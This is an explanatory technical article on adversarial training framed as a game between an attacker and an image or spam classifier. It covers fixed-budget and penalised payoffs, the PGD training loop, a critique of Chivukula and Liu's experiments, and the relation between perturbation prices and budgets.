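# Adversary–learner games in adversarial training: payoffs that weigh classification error against perturbation size

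## What game do the adversary and the learner play?

Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as pictures or emails into classes) harder to fool. During training, an attack alters the inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong, and the training procedure then adjusts the classifier to get the altered inputs right. Researchers often describe this as a game in which an adversary chooses the alterations to cause errors and a learner chooses the classifier, or its weights w, to keep errors low. In most experiments, both players are optimisation procedures running on the same machine.

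The game needs some limit on the adversary. Without one, the adversary could swap a picture of a dog for a picture of a cat, and no learner could recover the original label. The usual limit is a fixed cap on the size of the alteration. A less common choice is to give the adversary a payoff that rises with classification error and falls with the size of the alteration.

### Adversarial examples and their size

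An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the most familiar one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For each colour value, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's loss, the number that training minimises, and shifted the value by 0.007 in that direction. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person because the shift is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

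Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This can be large even when ε is tiny, because n exceeds 100,000 for an ordinary photograph. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same approach to work. Their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits.

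The perturbation, δ, is the change that the adversary adds to an input. There is more than one sensible way to measure its size. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values. If the adversary shifts each value by 0.007, the maximum norm is 0.007 and the L2 norm is 0.007 × √150,528, or about 2.7. Changing seven values by 1 each gives nearly the same L2 norm, but a maximum norm of 1.

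The two norms also lead to different attacks. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) derives the most damaging perturbation of a given size under each norm, treating the classifier as linear near the input. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. Under a maximum-norm limit ε, the best perturbation is ε·sign(g), which moves every value equally far. Under an L2 limit ε, it is ε·g/‖g‖₂, which moves the values that most affect the loss furthest.

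### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A payoff is the number that a player tries to maximise. A player's best response is the move that gives it the highest payoff against a fixed move by the other player. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which need not be true in a general-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is pure if neither player randomises and mixed otherwise.

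For example, suppose the learner has two classifiers to choose from. One errs whenever the adversary brightens a picture, the other whenever the adversary darkens it, and the adversary must do one or the other. The adversary gets 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the learner gets the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. It has no pure equilibrium, because whatever pair of moves the players choose, one of them would gain by switching. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin. The classifier then errs half the time, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

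A Stackelberg game adds an order of moves. A leader commits first, and a follower responds after seeing the leader's move. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the best commitment it can, given that the follower will play a best response, and the follower plays that response. In the toy game, a learner who must commit to a single classifier first will err every time, and an adversary who must move first will cause no errors.

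### Training against a fixed budget

Goodfellow and colleagues already remarked that one can read training on adversarial examples as "learning to play an adversarial game", and Huang and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem a year later. The version that became standard is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, the learner solves

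min over w of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack: find the perturbation within the budget ε that hurts most. The outer minimisation is the training: find weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. The limit ε is a hard budget, since the adversary pays nothing below it and cannot go above it at any price.

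No one can solve this exactly for a neural network, so practitioners alternate between the two players:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget.
3. Holding the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and take a small step that raises the loss. If the step overshoots the budget, pull the image back to the nearest allowed point. Repeat this a set number of times.
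4. Holding the perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to lower it.
5. Draw the next batch and build new perturbations against the new weights.

The attack in step 3 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a maximum-norm budget of 8, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255. Every weight update therefore requires seven rounds of gradient computation on the images first, which is the main reason adversarial training is computationally demanding.

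The adversary uses PGD to seek a full best response to the current weights, whereas the learner takes only one small step towards a better classifier before the adversary moves again. The justification for that small step is Danskin's theorem. If δ truly maximises the loss, then changing the weights to lower the loss at that δ also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions fail for these networks because their loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the case for the method is largely experimental. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture, the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot rule out an isolated and far more damaging perturbation that gradient-based methods fail to find.

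People usually have in mind a game in which L counts mistakes. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) write this game with the 0-1 error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. That error is flat except where it jumps between the two values, so its gradient gives neither player a direction to move in. In practice, both players use a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in such as cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label.

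In 2018 the loop produced a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 45.8% of attacked ones. Adversarial training has since become the most widely studied family of defences, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The paper reports a best attacked accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 for the same perturbation budget, and 62.12% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, for half that budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, usually with some loss of accuracy on unaltered data. Resistance to small perturbations does not make a classifier categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) built pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. Each classifier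 matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance level.

### Charging for the perturbation

Under a hard budget, a perturbation right at the limit costs the adversary no more than leaving the input alone. The penalised game changes that. On a single input, the adversary's payoff is

error(w, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂

The first term of the adversary's payoff rewards misclassification. With the 0-1 error, it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, however narrow the margin. With a surrogate loss, it also increases as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The second term subtracts λ for each unit of the perturbation's L2 length. The adversary can always choose δ = 0 and avoid this penalty, so its best payoff is never below the error on the unaltered input. With the 0-1 error, a perturbation longer than 1/λ is never worthwhile because its penalty exceeds 1,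 the most the adversary can gain. A hard budget is equivalent to no penalty up to length ε and an infinite penalty beyond it.

If the learner's payoff is the negative of the whole expression, the game is zero-sum and the training problem becomes

min over w of E [ max over δ of { L(w, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂ } ]

The game is general-sum if the learner's payoff is the negative of the classification error alone, because the adversary's penalty for perturbation size does not benefit the learner.

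The idea of charging the adversary is older than deep learning's troubles with pandas. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had spam in mind. A spammer rewrites a message x as A(x), a filter C labels the result, and each side has a utility, which is another word for payoff. In lightly simplified notation:

Spammer: U_A = Σ P(x, y) [ u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

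Filter: U_C = Σ P(x, y) [ u_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x) ]

Both sums run over all messages and their true classes, weighted by their probability P. u_A and u_C are each side's payoffs from the filter's classification. W is the spammer's penalty for changing features of the message, summed over the changes. V is the filter's penalty for measuring features, which is close to zero for email.

In the experiments, the spammer earned 20 for each spam message that got through. In the simplest scenario it could only add words, and it lost 1 for each word added, so adding words to get a message through was worthwhile up to about 20 words. Dividing these payoffs by 20 gives "error minus λ times size" with λ = 0.05 per added word. Each word is a yes-or-no feature, so the number of added words equals the squared L2 norm of the change. The filter earned 1 for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a missed spam message.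 It lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for blocking a legitimate email, but the spammer gained nothing when this happened, so the game is general-sum.

Dalvi and colleagues mostly studied one move by each side. On a collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94 when nobody tampered with them. The filter missed all 481 once the spammer played a best response by adding words. A filter that took this response into account missed 93. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, it also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. However, the spammer in this test was still attacking the old filter, and the new filter was given the spammer's exact costs.

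When both sides could keep moving, play never settled. The spammer padded messages with innocent-looking words, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, they came to look innocent again, and the filter's utility alternated between two values, much as in the toy game. The paper states that an equilibrium always exists when every possible change either costs one unit or is impossible, but leaves the general case open.

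In this framework the penalty for changing a feature can take almost any form. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, used a more regular one, a weighted sum of absolute changes, Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where xᵃ is the message the adversary would ideally send and aᵢ is the penalty for moving feature i by one unit. If every weight equals λ, this is λ times the L1 norm of the change δ = x − xᵃ. Using the L2 norm instead gives λ‖δ‖₂.

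## How have payoffs of error minus perturbation norm been built and tested?

In *Adversarial Deep Learning Models with Multiple Adversaries*, Chivukula and Liu (2019) gave an adversary a payoff that is almost exactly error minus a weight times the L2 norm of the perturbation. Their learner is a convolutional neural network, a common kind of image classifier, and their data come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

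Liu and Chawla published a forerunner of this game in 2010. In that game, too, the adversary altered the training data, the learner rebuilt its classifier, and the two repeated this until the adversary's payoff stopped rising. Liu and Chawla used convex losses, for which any local minimum is also the global one. A neural network's error is not convex, so Chivukula and Liu used random search instead. They first tried this with one adversary and a genetic algorithm in *Adversarial learning games with deep learning models* (2017). The 2019 paper adds a second search method and more adversaries.

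### The adversary's payoff

Each game concerns two digits, such as 7 and 9. The lower digit is the positive class and the higher digit the negative class. The adversary chooses a single perturbation δ and adds it to every image of the positive class, so as to make the network take 7s for 9s. Its payoff is

1 + k(1 − recall) − ‖δ‖₂

Recall is the share of positive images that the network labels as positive. If the network recognises 900 of 1,000 sevens, recall is 0.9 and the error, 1 − recall, is 0.1. Nines that the network labels as sevens do not affect recall.

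The weight k multiplies the error, whereas the perturbation price λ multiplies the norm. (Chivukula and Liu themselves write λ for k and α for δ.) Dividing the payoff by k gives

1/k + (1 − recall) − (1/k)‖δ‖₂

The leading 1/k is the same for every perturbation, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Dropping it leaves error minus λ times the norm, with λ = 1/k. Chivukula and Liu mostly used a weight of k = 10, which makes λ = 0.1. With that λ, an adversary should be willing to use a perturbation up to 3 units long to cut recall from 0.9 to 0.6.

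The payoff includes the constant 1 because the genetic algorithm picks candidates with probability proportional to their payoffs, which must therefore be positive. The payoff is positive only while the norm is less than 1 plus the weighted error.

An adversary that uses one perturbation δ for the whole class of sevens has to make it work on 7,293 different images. This is harder than fooling the network on one image, but the payoff subtracts the norm of δ only once.

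The learner's payoff is a constant minus the adversary's, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The perturbation norm does not depend on the network's weights, so the learner can increase its payoff only by reducing the error. Chivukula and Liu cast the adversary as the leader, which is debatable because their adversary searches against an already trained network.

### Searching without gradients

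This adversary can measure recall and has the average image of one or both classes, but it does not see the network's layers, loss or gradients. Evolutionary search suits an adversary with so little information. *Evolutionary generation of adversarial examples for deep and shallow machine learning models* (2016) had already used a genetic algorithm to find adversarial examples without access to a model's parameters. In *POBA-GA*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2019) used a genetic algorithm to attack one image at a time, scoring each candidate on the classifier's confidence and the size of the perturbation.

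Chivukula and Liu's genetic version works as follows:

1. Train the network on unaltered images.
2. Create a population of random perturbations and compute each one's payoff on the training images.
3. Take the perturbation with the highest payoff, add it to the training images and retrain the network on the result.
4. If the adversary's payoff has stopped rising, end the game.
5. Otherwise, draw half of the population at random, favouring high payoffs. Swap rectangular patches between pairs of these perturbations, then add random steps of up to 50 brightness levels to some of their pixel values.
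6. Compute the payoffs of the new population against the retrained network and return to step 3.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255. The experiments used populations of up to about 10,000, and Chivukula and Liu report that the game ended within 20 generations.

Their other method, simulated annealing, changes one perturbation a little at a time. Each move adds random steps of up to 20 levels inside a small square. The search always accepts a move that raises the payoff. It also accepts some moves that lower the payoff, which helps it escape local maxima, and it is meant to accept fewer of these as a setting called the temperature falls. The temperature starts at 1,000 and drops by 40% at a time until it is below 5. The search makes 50 moves at each temperature, or about 550 in total.

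### Results on pairs of digits

The scores are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of images labelled positive that really are positive. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. Chivukula and Liu scored a network trained on unaltered digits, first on unaltered test images and then on test images carrying the adversary's final perturbation. They then retrained the network on perturbed training images and scored it on the perturbed test images again. With the genetic search, the scores were:

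| Digits | Unaltered images | Under attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 5 and 8 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 3 and 8 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 7 and 9 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 6 and 8 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The score of 1.00 for 7 and 9 is rounded from 0.9987. Simulated annealing produced a similar pattern, with average scores of 0.92 on unaltered images, 0.63 under attack and 0.96 after retraining.

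Chivukula and Liu also varied the weight on error from 0.1 to 20, which is equivalent to fixing that weight at 1 and varying the weight on perturbation size from 10 down to 0.05. They ran this test with simulated annealing and concluded that error weights of 10 to 15, equivalent to perturbation weights of about 0.07 to 0.1, suited the game best. Across the full range, the attack lowered performance by at most 20%, and retraining raised it by up to 40%.

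In the version with several adversaries, five of them attack the same network. Chivukula and Liu formally model this as one game with many players, but simplify it to five separate two-player games and pool the resulting perturbations, so the adversaries never respond to each other. The learner then retrains on all five sets of altered images. For the digits 7 and 9, with genetic search, F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.68 under attack and rose to 0.99 after retraining.

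Chivukula and Liu conclude that five adversaries attack better than one. In their results, however, one adversary did more damage to the network trained on ordinary digits, whose average F1 under the genetic attack was 0.58 with one adversary and 0.65 with five. A likely reason is that pooling averages over five perturbations, whereas an adversary with five options would pick the most damaging. Quadri, in *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers*, also argues that a single adversary is a poor model of the settings where classifiers are deployed, and treats the problem as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which a player can be uncertain about which opponent it faces.

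### Problems with the 2019 experiments

Chivukula and Liu add a perturbation δ to the training images, retrain the network, and then test it on new digits with the same δ added. The network could therefore do well by learning to recognise δ itself. In the game between 7 and 9, only the 7s carry δ, so a network that detects it can classify an image as a 7 without using the shape of the digit. This may be how F1 reached 0.9987 on attacked images when it had been only 0.80 on unaltered ones.

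Extra training may also have helped, because 0.80 is a low score for MNIST. In later work from the same group, an ordinary network had F1 scores between 0.95 and 0.99 on unaltered digits, though 7 and 9 were not among the pairs. Testing the retrained network on unaltered images would help separate the two explanations. A more important missing test is a new search for perturbations against the retrained network. The five-adversary experiment could have approximated this with little extra work by training on four perturbations and testing on the fifth.

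The printed pseudocode also contains errors. It computes the error term as k times recall, although the payoff requires k times (1 − recall), so an adversary following it would prefer perturbations that leave the 7s easy to recognise. The stopping test is backwards. According to the text, the game continues while the adversary's payoff is rising, but the pseudocode continues only if the payoff has changed by less than 0.0001. Because the first comparison is with zero, both searches, run as printed, would almost always stop in the first round and return a random starting perturbation.

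These may just be mistakes in the write-up, and the code that produced the results may be correct. The drop in F1 does not show whether it is, since a large random perturbation would probably lower F1 too. Chivukula and Liu did not compare their attack with random perturbations of the same length.

The units of the perturbation norm are harder to explain. If the norm is in raw pixel units, the adversary should leave the images almost untouched, yet the published examples show digits with visibly altered strokes. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Changing 100 of them by a single brightness level gives an L2 norm of √100 = 10, which already equals the largest possible error term at a weight of 10. A visible change, such as brightening 20 pixels by 100 levels in all three colour channels, gives a norm of about 775.

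Dividing pixel values by 255 would reduce that 775 to about 3, and a weight of 10 would then make sense. But the paper doesn't mention rescaling, and other details don't fit well with it. Random starting values drawn uniformly from the full stated range, −255 to 255, would have a norm of about 32 even after rescaling. The annealing temperatures also look too high for payoffs on this scale. At a temperature of 5, the search would accept a move that lowers the payoff by 1 about 82% of the time.

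The weight sweep raises a similar doubt that does not depend on the units. At a weight of 0.1, error can add at most 0.1 to the payoff, so any perturbation longer than 0.1 is worse for the adversary than none. On a 0-to-1 scale, a perturbation of that length can change one pixel value by about 25 levels. The attack should nearly vanish at that end of the sweep, but Chivukula and Liu describe the attacked network as worse than the original without noting an exception for low weights. They do not report the length or payoff of any final perturbation, so readers cannot check how much perturbation the adversary used to cause the errors.

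These doubts also apply to the claim that the game reaches a Nash equilibrium. The stopping rule does not show that either player's final move is a best response to the other's. A random search can stop improving because it has run out of useful candidates. The adversary's payoff can also stall because the learner has just retrained against the last perturbation, even though a different one would work well against the new weights. A simple necessary check is to compare the adversary's payoff at the final perturbation with its payoff at δ = 0, where the norm penalty is zero. If the payoff is higher at δ = 0, the players are not at an equilibrium.

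### Charging for changes in a latent space

Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, moved the search away from pixels. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder summarises an image as a short list of means and variances and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The space of these summaries is called the latent space. The adversary shifts the means by δ_μ and the variances by δ_σ, and the decoder turns the result back into a picture. Its payoff is

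error − λ(‖δ_μ‖ + ‖δ_σ‖)

The penalty weight now multiplies the norms, as in the standard form. With the default settings, the adversary adjusts 100 numbers (50 means and 50 variances), compared with the 784 pixels in a digit image. It still applies one set of shifts to a whole class.

The search first measures how far apart the two classes are in the latent space. It then moves one number at a time from the positive class towards the negative class, in random steps, and keeps changes that raise the payoff. After each search, the learner retrains on both the original and altered images.

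Chivukula and colleagues call the game variable-sum, another term for general-sum. Rearranging their equation for the sum of the two payoffs gives the learner a payoff that rises with its own retraining cost. This is probably a sign error, and it has little bearing on the experiments, in which the learner retrains to reduce its loss.

The new payoff penalizes shifts in the latent space, where a small shift can change the pixels a lot and a large shift can change them little. Some alteration also goes without penalty, because even when both shifts are zero, the network receives the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction instead of the original image. This could matter for the small photographs of faces in the second set of experiments, where some of the attacks look like blurring. Chivukula and colleagues do not report how often the network misclassifies reconstructions with no shift.

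On seven pairs of digits, each made up of 8 and another digit, the ordinary network's error (100% minus the F1 score as a percentage) was 1–5% on unaltered images and 9–55% under attack. After retraining, it was 4–6%. For the faces, the adversary tried to make the network label photographs of eight other celebrities as Jackie Chan. Errors were 2–24% on unaltered photographs, 28–44% under attack and 10–27% after retraining.

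The size of the attack's effect depends partly on a threshold that the experimenters chose. In the pseudocode, the game ends once the adversary's payoff has risen and the error is above 15%, a point labeled in a comment as a Nash equilibrium. Chivukula and colleagues describe such thresholds as a way to control how much adversarial data enters the test. The retrained network is again tested on the perturbation it was trained on, but this time the test in the pseudocode also includes unaltered images.

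In the 2021 experiments, Chivukula and colleagues applied the new attack to networks trained with the two 2019 methods, a kind of test the 2019 paper lacked. On digits, these networks had errors of 26–29%, with an average of 27% for each method. The ordinary network averaged 22% and did better on six of the seven pairs. Some of that gap could be because the defended networks were weaker in general, which can't be ruled out without their scores on unaltered images. Still, whatever protection the 2019 training gave against its own perturbations did not carry over to this attack. The 2021 defence has not been tested against an attack it was not trained on.

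### A perturbation network trained by gradients

Two years before the 2019 paper, Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, had charged an adversary for perturbation size in a very different way. Their adversary is a neural network called a generator. For each image, it receives the gradient of the classifier's probability for the correct label, which shows how each pixel affects that probability, and it outputs a perturbation. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

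p(correct label | x + δ) + c‖δ‖₂²

Minimising the probability of the correct label is the same as maximising 1 minus that probability, which is a surrogate for error. The adversary's payoff is therefore this surrogate error minus c times the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. Because the norm is squared, doubling the perturbation's length quadruples the penalty.

The generator and the classifier take turns making one gradient step. The classifier minimises the average of its cross-entropy losses on the original and perturbed images. Only the generator is penalised for perturbation size, and the two players use different measures of error, so the game is general-sum.

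Lee and colleagues found that c, the weight on the perturbation norm, needed careful tuning. If c is too low, the generator produces huge perturbations, and if it is too high, it produces none. In between, the generator can vary the size of the perturbation from image to image. Lee and colleagues saw this as an advantage over the fast gradient method, which perturbs every image by the same amount even though the classifier is much easier to fool on some images than on others. When they trained a generator against a fixed classifier, its perturbations caused more errors than fast-gradient perturbations of the same size, as long as the perturbations were small.

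It is less clear that the generator kept up once the classifier was training too. Lee and colleagues argued that one generator step per turn is enough if the classifier changes slowly. However, they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.001 for the classifier and 0.000001 for the generator. These settings let the classifier change much faster than the generator.

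The clearest result is higher accuracy on unaltered images. Averaged over 50 runs with a small classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.5% to 80.3%, compared with about 78% for training with the fast gradient method. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 50.4%. Lee and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison by accuracy on held-out data, so the weight on perturbation size was one that helps ordinary classification, and the best weight for resisting attacks could be different. Training took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method.

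The evidence on robustness is weaker. Lee and colleagues tested their classifier with one-step gradient attacks under an L2 limit, and it resisted them better than a classifier trained with the fast gradient method. They did not try a multi-step attack such as PGD, or train a new generator against the finished classifier. But they did test with a different attack from the one used in training, unlike Chivukula and Liu, who measured their retraining scores with the training attack.

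*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) lists the Generative Adversarial Trainer among the early defences of this kind. It also describes a generator whose final layer keeps every perturbation within a hard size limit, so the payoff needs no size penalty to keep perturbations bounded.

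## What does the perturbation price make the adversary do?

Chivukula and Liu's results do not show how the perturbation price affected the adversary, but for a simple enough classifier one can work out the adversary's best response by hand. That response depends heavily on how the payoff measures error and whether it squares the perturbation's norm.

### Attacking only what is close

With the 0-1 error, the only property of a correctly classified input that matters is its distance d from the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. Moving the input just across the boundary gives the adversary 1 − λd, and leaving it alone gives 0. A shorter move adds a penalty without causing an error, and a longer one only increases the penalty. The adversary therefore attacks if d is less than 1/λ and otherwise does nothing. If the penalty uses the squared norm instead, crossing the boundary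 gives 1 − λd², so the adversary attacks if d is less than 1/√λ. Under either penalty, the adversary leaves already misclassified inputs alone.

An adversary that also has a hard budget ε can move a point by at most ε or 1/λ, whichever is smaller. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this in which λ and ε are both below 1, so ε is always the smaller limit and the price only deters attacks that could not succeed anyway.

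As an example, suppose each input is a single number. Half the inputs belong to class A and follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other half belong to class B and follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The classifier labels an input A if it is above 0 and B otherwise. Without an adversary, it misclassifies 15.9% of inputs.

With a penalty of λ = 2 per unit of plain norm, the adversary has a reach of 0.5. It moves every A between 0 and 0.5 to just below 0 and every B between −0.5 and 0 to just above 0, and leaves all other inputs where they are. The error rate rises to 30.9%. The attacked inputs move by 0.27 on average, or 0.040 averaged over all inputs. The penalty is therefore 2 × 0.040 = 0.080, and the payoff is 0.309 − 0.080 = 0.229. If the penalty uses the squared norm instead, still at λ = 2, the reach grows to 0.71,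 the error rate to 38.5% and the payoff to 0.301. Squaring reduces the penalty for moves shorter than 1 and increases it for longer ones, so a value of λ means little unless one knows whether it multiplies the norm or its square.

The 0.229 is also the classifier's average error rate across all hard budgets from 0 to 0.5. An input at distance d is misclassified under every budget between d and 1/λ. Those budgets make up a share 1 − λd of the range, which equals the adversary's payoff from that input after subtracting the perturbation penalty λd.

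Chivukula and Liu's adversary has to move a whole class at once. In the example, suppose it shifts every A to the left by s and counts only errors on A. At λ = 2 its best shift is zero, because no shift raises the error rate on A by more than about 0.36 per unit moved. At λ = 0.1, their usual value, the best shift is 2.66, and 95% of the As are misclassified. As λ falls below roughly 0.36, the best shift jumps from 0 to about 1.5.

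### Linear classifiers and weight decay

Training replaces the 0-1 error with a surrogate loss, which changes the adversary's behaviour. A linear classifier computes a score w·x and picks the class by the sign of the score. If the correct class y is labelled +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. A common surrogate is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)). When the margin is below 1, this loss rises by one unit for every unit the margin falls.

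The most harmful direction runs along w, against the correct class, and moving an input a distance t in that direction raises the loss by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. The only thing left to choose is t:

| Limit on the adversary | Best length t | Gain in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hard budget ε | ε | ε‖w‖ |
| Price λ‖δ‖² | ‖w‖/(2λ) | ‖w‖²/(4λ) |
| Price λ‖δ‖, with ‖w‖ ≤ λ | 0 | 0 |
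| Price λ‖δ‖, with ‖w‖ > λ | unlimited | unlimited |

With the squared penalty, moving the input by t gives the adversary a net gain of t‖w‖ − λt², which peaks at t = ‖w‖/(2λ). For example, if ‖w‖ = 2 and λ = 5, the adversary moves the input by 0.2. This raises the classification loss by 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.2, so the net gain is 0.2. In the zero-sum game, the learner loses the same amount.

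A learner facing the squared price therefore minimises its ordinary loss plus ‖w‖²/(4λ). This is weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting by penalising large weights. The decay is strong when λ is small, because the adversary is then penalised less for perturbing the input. Under a plain price the payoff is t(‖w‖ − λ), which has no interior maximum. The adversary does nothing while ‖w‖ is at or below λ, but the loss has no upper limit once ‖w‖ exceeds λ, so λ acts as a cap on ‖w‖. With real images, the pixel range limits how large the perturbation can get.

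With a squared perturbation penalty, the adversary's maximum payoff on an input is max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ‖w‖²/(4λ)). The hinge loss is flat for inputs that the classifier gets right by a wide margin, so the ‖w‖²/(4λ) term has only a partial effect on those inputs, or none if the margin is large enough. Huang and colleagues derived the counterpart with a hard perturbation budget ε for logistic regression, whose loss is similar to the hinge but smooth. The adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖, and the learner minimises the usual logistic loss at the lowered margins.

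That makes the adversary an odd regulariser. In an example from Huang and colleagues, with a single input x = 1 of class +1 and ε = 0.5, the extra loss that the adversary causes rises to about 0.19 when w is near 2, then shrinks to less than 0.01 by w = 10, whereas the penalty from ordinary weight decay would keep growing. When a straight line separates the two classes perfectly, plain logistic regression has no finite best weights, because scaling them up always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues point out that an adversary is guaranteed to fix this only if the gap between the classes is narrow enough for its perturbations to close.

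The link between worst-case perturbations and penalties on weights predates adversarial examples. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) traces it to a 1997 result by El Ghaoui and Lebret, who showed that making a least-squares fit robust to bounded changes in its data amounts to Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights. Later work found similar equivalences for the LASSO, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for support vector machines.

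For a neural network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g, takes the place of w. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that a small hard budget ε adds ε‖g‖ to a smooth loss, up to terms of order ε². With a squared price, the same approximation adds ‖g‖²/(4λ) instead, provided λ is large enough to keep the perturbations small.

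The perturbation then has length ‖g‖/(2λ), so the same λ produces different lengths on different inputs. In logistic regression with cross-entropy loss, ‖g‖ equals ‖w‖ times the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. An input with 99% on the wrong class therefore gets a perturbation 99 times as long as one with 1% on it. The adversary makes its longest perturbations on inputs that are already misclassified, whereas under the 0-1 error it would leave those inputs unchanged.

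### When the price cannot keep up

Some losses grow so fast that a price fails to hold the adversary back. Consider a linear model that predicts a number, with the squared loss r², where r is the gap between the prediction and the truth. Moving the input a distance t in the worst direction turns the loss into (|r| + t‖w‖)². With a squared price, the adversary's best payoff is

r² × λ/(λ − ‖w‖²) if λ > ‖w‖²

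and there is no upper limit if λ is smaller (or equal, unless r is exactly zero). *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) derives this formula. The adversary now multiplies the loss, where it previously added to it. If ‖w‖ = 1, the loss doubles at λ = 2, grows elevenfold at λ = 1.1 and has no limit at λ = 1. The best perturbation is also proportional to |r|, so the inputs that the model already predicts badly move furthest.

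A penalty proportional to distance never limits the adversary here, because the squared loss grows with the square of t and the penalty only with t. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) proves this for a penalty on any power of the distance below 2, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a survey, gives the same reason for pairing the squared loss with a squared distance. The 0-1 error avoids the problem because it never exceeds 1. For a neural network, whether a squared-distance penalty limits the adversary depends on whether λ exceeds a bound on the curvature of the loss.

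### A price is not a budget

People often treat a price and a hard budget as two ways of writing the same thing. Lagrange duality, the theory that connects constraints to penalties, supports this only in part. For any λ of zero or more,

worst error within budget ε ≤ λε + max over δ of { error − λ‖δ‖ }

because a perturbation within the budget incurs a penalty of at most λε. This needs no assumptions about the classifier. Every price therefore gives a ceiling on the damage that a budgeted adversary can do, and one can look for the price with the lowest ceiling.

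If the error is concave in δ, meaning that each further unit of perturbation in a given direction adds no more error than the last, the lowest ceiling equals the true worst case. Some price then leads the adversary to the same perturbation as the budget does. In the linear case above, a budget of ε matches a price of λ = ‖w‖/(2ε) on the squared perturbation size. This match is easily lost during training because the matching price depends on the weights. If the learner's weights double while λ stays fixed, the adversary's perturbations also double, whereas a hard budget would keep them at size ε.

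Classification error is usually not concave, so the ceiling can exceed the true worst case for every λ. Suppose an input lies at distance 1 from the boundary and the budget is 0.5. The adversary cannot cause an error, so the true worst case is 0. The ceiling is 0.5λ + max(0, 1 − λ), which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at λ = 1.

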